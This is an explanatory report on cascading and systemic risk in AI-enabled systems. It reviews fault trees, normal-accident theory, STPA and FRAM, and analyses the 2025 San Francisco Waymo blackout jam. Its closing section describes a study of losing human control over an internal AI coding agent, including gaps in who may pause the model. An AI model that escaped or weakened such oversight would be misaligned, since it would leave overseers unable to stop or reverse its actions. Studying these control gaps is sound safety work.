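# Assessing Systemic and Cascading Risk in AI-Enabled Systems, and Stress-Testing for the Unforeseen

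## What is a cascading risk, and why does checking each part not reveal it?

A cascading risk is the possibility that one disturbance will change the conditions under which other parts or systems work, so that its effect spreads or grows. Engineers and economists have long studied such risks in power grids, chemical plants, air traffic and banking. The same risks arise in AI-enabled systems, such as driverless taxis and software that screens benefit claims. In these systems, a model trained on data does some of the perceiving, deciding or acting alongside ordinary software, equipment and people. Engineers traditionally begin a safety assessment by working out how each part can break, how often it does so and what happens next. That approach misses accidents in which every part works as designed.

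*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a newer hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes how car ferries linking islands on the coast of Washington state came to a standstill even though the ferries, the cars and the cars' anti-theft devices all worked. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

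### The basic terms

A *component failure* occurs when a part stops meeting its specification, as when a valve stays shut after the command to open. No component failed in the ferry jam. A *loss* is an outcome that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. For the ferry operator, a day of stranded cars is a loss even though nobody was hurt.

A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers can't control, but they can control the release. Analysts distinguish hazards from losses because designers can control hazards. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in the air can crash, because aircraft designers don't want to prevent flight.

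A *cascade* is a chain in which one disturbance changes the conditions for other parts or systems. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, describe an extreme event that cuts electricity. The outage disrupts water treatment, hospitals, transport and communications, and each disruption worsens the others and slows repairs.

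*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole network or sector stops working, rather than just one member. The closure of one bank is a problem for that bank and its customers, whereas a halt in payments between all banks is systemic. Logan and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for risk in interdependent systems whose consequences can cascade and grow across sectors, and EU law gives it yet another meaning. The narrower sense is useful because it separates systemic failure from cascading failure, which often occur together. A cascade can stay local, as it did on the ferries, and a sector can stop without any cascade if all its members rely on the same faulty software and fail at the same time.

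### How analysts check a system part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis is a classical method that starts from single parts. The analyst lists each part, the ways it can fail, how likely each failure is and how it would affect the whole system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Of these failures, 90% are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier runs. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The last 5% are spread across 28 rarer modes, which the analysts cautiously assume would also bring it down.

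Each amplifier therefore contributes 5 in 100,000 for short circuits and another 5 in 100,000 for the rarer modes. Together, the two amplifiers give a 2-in-10,000 chance that a single fault stops the system. A simpler count, which assumes that any fault in either amplifier stops the system, gives a figure ten times higher. The extra detail is useful here, but the table covers only single faults, not combinations.

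A fault tree shows how combinations of faults could produce an unwanted outcome, called the "top event". The analyst starts with the top event and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the faults below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose that cooling stops if the main pump fails and either the backup pump or the backup's power supply also fails. The smallest combinations of faults that stop cooling, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are the main pump with the backup pump and the main pump with the power supply. If each of the three items fails once in 100 uses, independently of the others, the probability that both items in a given pair fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The top event then has a probability of about 2 in 10,000.

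An event tree runs the other way, starting from an initiating event, such as a fire, and branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. To estimate how often a sequence occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. If a fire starts on average once in 100 years and the sprinklers fail in one fire out of 20, an unchecked fire occurs once in 2,000 years. Fault trees usually supply the probabilities for the branches. Together, event trees and fault trees make up a probabilistic risk assessment. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an assessment of a machine like the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

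The same multiplication explains why long chains of good parts can disappoint. Take a task with twenty steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time regardless of the others. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one run in five contains at least one failure.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

An engineer who trusts that 82% must assume that someone listed the ways each step can fail, that the steps fail independently, and that harm begins with a failure. Engineers had relied on each of these assumptions and been wrong well before AI was involved.

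Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. A fault that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated probability of failure, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

Careful analysts can drop the default assumption that parts fail independently, but they must still notice what connects the parts. The NASA manual's section on failures with a common cause treats a cut set of identical valves as a warning, since one manufacturing defect could disable them all. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the same battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, so the system was unavailable when the crew needed it.

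The belief that harm begins with a failure is the hardest of the three to correct. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of her career arguing against it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product year after year while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant that never opens is safe but unreliable, because it harms nobody and produces nothing. The two properties can also conflict. For example, an aircraft carrier that allowed landings only in perfect weather would have fewer accidents but would train its pilots badly for combat.

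Leveson and Thomas's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected contact with the ground. The legs also produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines, by their account 40 metres above the surface. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications. A second computer running the same program would also have cut the engines too early.

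The missing requirement was itself a fault that an analyst could have put in the fault tree, and the manual does allow for software errors. But the analyst would first have had to know about the interaction between the legs and the engine control, and a method that examines legs and software separately gives no particular reason to look for it.

### Whether such accidents are normal

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traces his theory to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the staff could have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with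 the insight that saved the rest.

Perrow describes two properties of a system. Its interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, for instance through shared equipment or feedback loops. Its coupling is tight when steps must follow a fixed order without delay and substitutes exist only where designers put them. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to follow. A university has many complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that small failures in such a plant will eventually combine in a way that gets past the safeguards, and will spread before anyone understands them. He calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the properties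 of the system, even if they rarely happen.

He thinks better management can only partly solve the problem. Tightly coupled systems need fast decisions from the centre, but only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction, and an organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Where one accident could kill hundreds of people, he wants society to abandon the technology, scale it back or redesign it.

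Perrow's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes, and does not count them as normal accidents. He also stresses how much has to go wrong before a hazard becomes a catastrophe. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but none met the conditions that made Bhopal so deadly. A system with no recorded casualties can therefore still have many hazards.

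A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with hardly an accident. Roberts, who helped found this research, describes it in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which it called high-reliability organisations. Their staff trained continually. Carriers used twenty different communication devices, and one crew member would watch another carry out a task. Decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency they passed to whoever had the expertise, regardless of rank. If this account is right, an organisation can switch between central and local control, and Perrow's dilemma is easier to escape than he thought.

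Roberts concedes that researchers in the field have never agreed on a definition, and that most of them still choose organisations already thought to be reliable. Unless these are compared with organisations that followed the same practices and still had accidents, nobody can say that the practices produced their safety record. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations chosen had unusual advantages. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors with ample space between aircraft, so the system is loosely coupled by design. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may call off a landing, which works because the aircraft can almost always circle again safely over a nearly empty sea. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on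 a crossing runway.

They criticize Perrow just as strongly. He places whole industries on a chart, with aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet airlines have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which sits low on the chart, has killed many people. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because Perrow expects most mining accidents to be ordinary component failures, and his theory concerns a rare kind of accident that barely affects an industry's overall rate. That rarity also makes the theory hard to test, and he admitted that he may partly have judged an industry's complexity from its accidents. The better objection is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. Two reactors can differ greatly in coupling, so it is too strong to call accidents "inevitable" for an entire industry.

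Leveson and colleagues also find that both camps assume accidents start with failures. High-reliability researchers suppose that accidents will not happen if every person and part works reliably, and even Perrow's normal accident starts with several small failures. But the Mars lander accident happened without any such failure.

### What changes when a part is an AI model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a short position paper that argues from engineering principles and offers no accident data. They recommend treating AI components as untrusted black boxes, because nobody knows exactly how they work, and surrounding them with external checks.

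The first difficulty is that an AI system's possible failures cannot all be listed. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, but a driving model meets combinations of streets, weather and human behaviour that no one can write down beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, as containing huge numbers of individually rare defects that further training suppresses only imperfectly.

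The analyst also needs a way to tell a failed part from a working one. A dead sensor gives no reading, but a false, fluent summary looks the same as a true one, and the next person or program in the chain may well accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that for much of the office work people now give to language models, it is hard even to specify a correct result. Checking that work will often take more AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby want the checker to differ from the system it monitors, since two similar models may miss the same errors.

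A failure rate summarises a part's past behaviour, and it predicts future behaviour only while the part stays the same. When a developer retrains a model, the old failure rate describes a version no longer in use, even if the specification has not changed. The developer can also update every copy at once, so thousands of machines can acquire the same flaw on the same day.

Finally, people adjust to the software around them. Leveson and Thomas report a case without AI from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals kept breaking although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to rest, and pilots who did not feel the dip braked harder and longer. The remedy was to add the dip to the software, since stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom. A clerk who checks an AI system's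 recommendations may similarly look less closely after months of good ones. The clerk's lapses then depend on the software's record, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimates the chance that an error gets past both.

Harm can also occur without any malfunction. A research assistant that helps an attacker find holes in a computer network is doing what it was built to do, and the robotaxis that stood still in San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025 had not broken down. Bloomfield and Rushby expect more such harm as AI becomes embedded in social life, because the system then extends further than its designers assumed. They name Perrow's "normal accidents" as one result.

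### What component analysis still does well

Perrow regards component failures as vastly more frequent than system accidents. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) also attributes many of today's losses to component failures, but finds that harmful interactions among parts that work as designed are growing in number and importance. The classical methods suit components such as a driverless taxi's brakes, cameras and wiring. They also help engineers decide where to spend money. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the probability of the top event.

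Nuclear power is the best test of what such analysis can and cannot do. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, proposed to estimate the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, accepted the idea with misgivings, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study appeared in 1975 with very low accident probabilities and a confident summary. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in that agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that an outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and that the Commission disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Small coolant leaks and operator error both played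 a part in it, and the study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

The analysts had found a real weakness but had far too little data to say how likely it was. Fault trees for AI-enabled systems are likewise more useful for finding weak points than for calculating exact odds. What they can find depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Logan and colleagues sort methods into three tiers, and their example for the lowest is adding up the cost of replacing several bridges destroyed by a tsunami. Following the damage into other systems, as when a lost bridge delays an ambulance, takes methods from the middle tier. The highest tier is for situations in which people and systems react to the disruption, and to each other, in ways that no one can yet describe with confidence.

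## How can a robotaxi fleet jam a city when no vehicle is broken?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and by evening driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure".

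### The blackout, hour by hour

The fullest accounts are two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Waymo submitted the first on 30 January 2026. Three weeks earlier it had refused to give the commission any figures, saying they were trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The city's transport agency replied on 13 February on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency departments.

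Waymo (2026) reports that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon. The company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote human helper a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits for the answer. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 3 PM it began calling some cars back to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM and started parking its cars or returning them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

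The city's records show trouble well before 5 PM. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who set out for the burning substation at 2:18 PM had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get through. A surge in requests nearly three hours later cannot explain why that car was in the way. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 PM met another stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. A third Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency services hotline about it at 5:43 PM and was still on hold ten minutes later. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie was by then texting Waymo's co-chief executive about the same fire. The executive replied at 8:24 PM that all locations were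 clear.

Suspending the service stopped new trips but left cars on the streets. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 PM. In seven cases a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. They received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

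### What the stop count measures

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more, a measure defined by the commission's reporting rules. That is about two stops per car, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though only 829 were in the area. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews had moved two more. The city counted at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars.

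Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals but came from congestion, erratic human drivers or ordinary waits, such as a crowded merge. It therefore rejects the total as a measure of its effect on traffic. That caveat is reasonable, but the count also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes and gives no durations or locations for the rest. The 96% includes cars that moved off after three minutes as well as those that took forty. Waymo treats those details as confidential, so the city cannot work out how much of the jam the cars caused. The city says its own figures are too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, and it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

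The explanation for the stops also comes largely from Waymo. In the first days, several experts suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile phone coverage and cut the cars off from their helpers. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests to those helpers, fits the timing better, since most cars handled dark traffic signals for hours before the requests piled up. But phone masts running out of backup power in the late afternoon could have produced a similar pattern, and the request logs needed to settle the question are not public.

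### How a cautious rule overloads its helpers

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars. The checks make sense for a single car, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong move at a dark intersection could kill someone. They had worked in smaller outages, and on the day of the blackout the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

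But all the cars share the same helpers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. They only answer requests and do not watch the cars. One helper for every 43 cars is enough as long as the cars need help at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help in the same hour. Even if all 70 helpers had dealt only with San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars to help.

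An example with invented figures shows how the jam builds up. Suppose that 800 cars are driving in a blackout, that each moving car asks for help 0.15 times a minute (about once every seven minutes), and that the helpers can clear 80 requests a minute. At the start, 800 cars send 120 requests a minute, so the queue grows by about 40 cars in the first minute. A stopped car sends no further requests, which means that the inflow shrinks as the queue grows. The fleet settles when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the helpers can clear:

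0.15 × moving cars = 80, so moving cars ≈ 533

The other 267 cars are stopped. Since the helpers release 80 of them a minute, each stop lasts 267 ÷ 80, or about 3.3 minutes. The queue reaches 90% of its final length within about 15 minutes.

| Requests per moving car per minute (invented) | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nearly all 800 | very few | short |
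| 0.15 | 533 | 267 | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.20 | 400 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 0.30 | 267 | 533 | 6.7 minutes |

The tipping point is 0.1 requests per car per minute, when 800 cars send 80 requests a minute, the most the helpers can handle. Below that rate, almost no backlog forms. A rise from 0.04 to 0.08 would double the helpers' work but barely lengthen waits, whereas a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 stops a third of the fleet. An operator who judged the rule by waiting times in small outages would therefore see little sign of trouble.

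Growth alone can push a fleet past the same point. If each car sends 0.09 requests a minute, 800 cars send 72 a minute and the helpers keep up. If the company adds 200 cars and no helpers, the fleet sends 90 a minute, and about 111 cars stand still in an outage no worse than the last. After the blackout, Waymo wrote that it was adjusting its confirmation checks to suit its current scale.

The example leaves out the effect of stopped cars on traffic. A stopped car holds up the vehicles behind it, and the disruption can trigger help requests from other robotaxis, so a real backlog could grow larger than this one.

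Operators can't realistically hire enough staff to help every car in the worst hour. Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait, assuming that calls arrive independently. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the formula to a future in which all American cars drive themselves. If each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours of driving, 19,072 helpers working in shifts could support the whole country. But Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If all of them needed help at once, all 19,072 helpers together could serve about one in eight.

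Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, drop the assumption that requests for help arrive independently and study requests that arrive in large batches. In their analysis, the number of helpers needed grows in proportion to batch size. Their batches come from a single car that consults many people about what might happen next, but they note that disasters also produce batches. A company that staffed for a citywide batch would need close to one helper per car and would lose most of the savings from removing the drivers.

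The hotline for emergency services was a second bottleneck. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests at a city hearing in March 2026. The effects of the power failure had thus spread from traffic signals to cars, then to helpers, and then to the dispatchers who send out ambulances. But the surge doesn't fully explain the slow answers. SFMTA describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers called the hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

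### Waymo's fixes and the jams that followed

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. In the invented example, marking the region could bring the request rate back below 0.1, and the alert would matter most in the first 15 minutes. According to KQED, Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers.

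The drawback of marking a region is that cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the jams would not have lasted if the cars had been free to go without that check. Whether that is safe depends on how often a helper's answer keeps a car from a dangerous crossing, and Waymo's account of the blackout does not include that figure.

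The next big jam, which was unrelated to dark signals, came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen helpers cannot free 100 cars at once. This is an expert's reading of the event, and Waymo has not confirmed it. KQED reported in August that a city supervisor had sent a letter of inquiry about the breakdown.

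On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through streets flooded by rain (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Engadget). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At about 10:20 AM, a car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Around the same time, a rider posted that their car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that they could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. The rider guessed that too many people were calling at once. Waymo paused the service at around 11 AM.

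The cars had the opposite problem in May of that year, when Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). Cars got stuck in a flood in Atlanta later that month, even though the company had already added protections with the recall. It is unknown whether those protections made the cars more hesitant in November. Any such fix has to balance the danger to passengers of entering water too readily against the risk of blocking the street by stopping too readily.

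Fixing each trigger therefore helps against a repeat of the same event but does little against the next one. Waymo had foreseen dark signals and had a rule for them, but it had not prepared for the number of cars that would apply the rule at once, and a longer list of triggers would not have supplied that number. Simulation can search for unusual situations, and a System-Theoretic Process Analysis would cover what happens when a helper's answer comes too late. In all three jams, many cars stopped in the roadway within a short time and people could not clear them fast enough, although the December jam is the only one for which Waymo has said that its helpers fell behind.

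Pausing the service works against many triggers if a warning comes first. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo stopped all rides in San Francisco from 4 AM on 23 November 2026, ahead of further storms. A pause leaves riders without service, which Leveson and colleagues would call safe but unreliable. A substation fire or an earthquake comes without warning, and even a flood warning can come too late. Waymo said that streets in Atlanta flooded before the authorities had issued a flash flood advisory.

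The city wants measures for such cases that do not depend on the cause. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The fire and emergency departments want their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher trying to get a Waymo car out of the way was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message. At the March hearing, Waymo's representative would not commit to a direct feed.

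## How do analysts find hazards that arise between working parts?

According to Waymo, neither the cars nor their remote helpers had to malfunction for the December blackout to jam the streets. Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems in advance. They describe a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive information, then look for situations in which giving or not giving a command would be dangerous. They can use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to trace how ordinary variation in several activities can add up to harm. Both methods list ways harm could occur but don't estimate their probabilities.

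STPA has four steps. The example below applies them to an imagined robotaxi company and focuses on one command, a remote helper's confirmation that a waiting car may proceed.

### Naming the losses and hazards

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they value, and writes down each value as something they could lose. Three losses are enough here:

- L-1: Someone dies or suffers an injury.
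- L-2: An emergency vehicle arrives late.
- L-3: People cannot travel through part of the city.

The hazards come next. They describe the whole system and say nothing yet about causes:

- H-1: A car drives into the path of another road user (leads to L-1).
- H-2: Cars stand where they block traffic (leads to L-2 and L-3).

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "brake failure" as hazards, because an analyst who names one cause this early tends to overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since it doesn't specify what the designers have to prevent. As a rule of thumb, a list of more than seven to ten hazards contains too much detail.

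Analysts turn a hazard into a constraint by stating what must not happen, such as cars stopping where they block traffic. If cars block traffic anyway, a second constraint requires someone to notice the blockage and clear it before an emergency vehicle needs the road.

### Drawing the control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers in order of authority, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Each controller has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. This is a set of stored values in software and a set of beliefs in a person. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong or out of date.

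| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| City officials | Ask the company to move a car or avoid a street | Reports from emergency crews, replies from the company |
| Fleet dispatcher | Send cars out, recall them, suspend service | Position and status of each car |
| Remote helper | Confirm that the car may proceed | The car's request and camera images |
| Driving software | Steer, brake, accelerate | Sensor readings |

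The drawing can expose gaps before anyone examines individual commands. In this imagined company, the dispatcher has the cars' locations but not the number of requests waiting for the helpers, and could keep sending cars into an area where the helpers are already behind. Waymo added an alert for surging requests only after the blackout. The helpers in the imagined company also have no direct line to the city, so they learn that a fire engine needs a certain street only if the dispatcher passes that on.

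### Testing one command in four ways

Whether a confirmation is dangerous depends on the situation. In the third step, the analyst therefore looks for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard in one of four ways.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The helper does not confirm when the car is blocking a lane and the way ahead is clear | H-2 |
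| Given | The helper confirms while a pedestrian is in the car's path | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The helper confirms only after the car has stood in the lane long enough to hold up a fire engine | H-2 |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The confirmation stays valid after cross traffic has started to move | H-1 |

A click on a button has no duration, so the last row makes sense only if the analyst treats the confirmation as a permission that lasts for some time. The analyst may then find that nobody has decided when the permission expires. An engineer looking for broken parts would have no reason to ask about this.

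### From unsafe commands to a requirement

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might occur. The handbook gives analysts rather loose guidance here, according to Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a shorter manual from the Finnish research centre VTT. A more formal procedure comes from one of the handbook's own authors. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, follows the control loop round and looks for trouble in four places. For the late confirmation, these give the following scenarios:

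- **The decision.** The request reaches the helper at once, but the helper answers late because hundreds of other cars are also waiting.
- **The feedback.** The request does not show that the car is blocking a lane, so the helper first answers a car in a parking bay.
- **The path of the command.** The helper confirms in time, but a crowded phone network delivers the answer late.
- **The response.** The confirmation arrives in time, but the car cannot move because another stopped robotaxi is in front of it.

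For each place, the analyst has to look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. In the first and last scenarios, for example, nothing has broken. Thomas reports that experts on one real project suggested several such causes for a single scenario in less than 15 minutes.

The first scenario leads to the requirement that *the company must answer every request within a set time, even when all the cars in an area ask at once*. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving the remedy open at this stage to avoid ruling out a better one. The company could hire more helpers, keep fewer cars on the road, or let cars cross some intersections without asking. The last option makes H-1 more likely, so the analyst would have to repeat the steps for the changed design.

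The requirement is also incomplete, because STPA can show that a late answer is dangerous but not how late is too late or how many requests the helpers can handle. Those figures have to come from a calculation like the earlier queue example, from a simulation or from a trial.

Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander. The analyst supposes that the touchdown signal correctly shows the lander is still in the air, but the computer shuts off the engines anyway. This leads to a missing requirement, that the software must not shut off the engines without a current sign of landing. Thomas already knew why the lander had crashed, so the demonstration explains the procedure but does not test it.

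### How ordinary variation adds up

STPA works best when someone can say which command was wrong. Sometimes every command is reasonable and the conditions have merely shifted a little in several places at once. FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is meant for such cases. The analyst divides the work into activities, called functions, and describes each by up to six aspects. For the function "answer a car's request", they could be:

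- **Input**, which starts the activity: the car's request.
- **Output**, which is its result: the helper's answer.
- **Precondition**, which must hold beforehand: a working video link to the car.
- **Resource**, which the activity uses up: the helper's time.
- **Control**, which regulates it: the company's rules on when to confirm.
- **Time**, which limits it: how long the car can wait before it blocks traffic.

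Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as another aspect of the next, such as its input. The driving function produces requests, which are the input for the helpers. A third function, setting the company's rules, regulates both, so a change in the rules affects cars and helpers together. After recording the couplings, the analyst asks how each function's output normally varies, and what happens if several outputs are at the unfavorable end of their range on the same day.

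The queue from the blackout example shows why the combination matters. Suppose again that 800 cars each ask for help 0.09 times a minute and that the helpers can clear 80 requests a minute. On a busy evening, the dispatcher may have 10% more cars out, each car may ask 10% more often, and each answer may take 10% longer. If requests arrive evenly, the results are:

| Conditions | Requests per minute | Helpers' capacity per minute | Cars stopped |
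|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 72 | 80 | very few |
| 10% more cars | 79 | 80 | very few |
| 10% more requests per car | 79 | 80 | very few |
| Answers take 10% longer | 72 | 73 | very few |
| All three together | 87 | 73 | about 145 |

A manager who looked into any one of these changes would find nothing wrong with it. Hollnagel calls the combined effect resonance. FRAM maps the couplings but does not calculate the combined effect, and the map is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of how people actually do the work, which often differs from the written procedure.

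### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied both methods, and a third for early designs, to an AI coding agent that writes and runs software for the company that developed it. They studied how the company could lose control, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no triggering event to start from.

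Carlucci and colleagues pieced together this generic company from laws and from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their findings concern the public record and not any real developer's practice.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a method for early designs that exist only as written plans, and it also suits systems that outsiders know only from documents. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. In a model with 21 control relationships, this check found about 50 points where the published description was incomplete or inconsistent.

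Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The developers may well have assigned people to the risk assessments and incident reports without naming them publicly. Outsiders might expect to learn who is responsible, since California law requires both.

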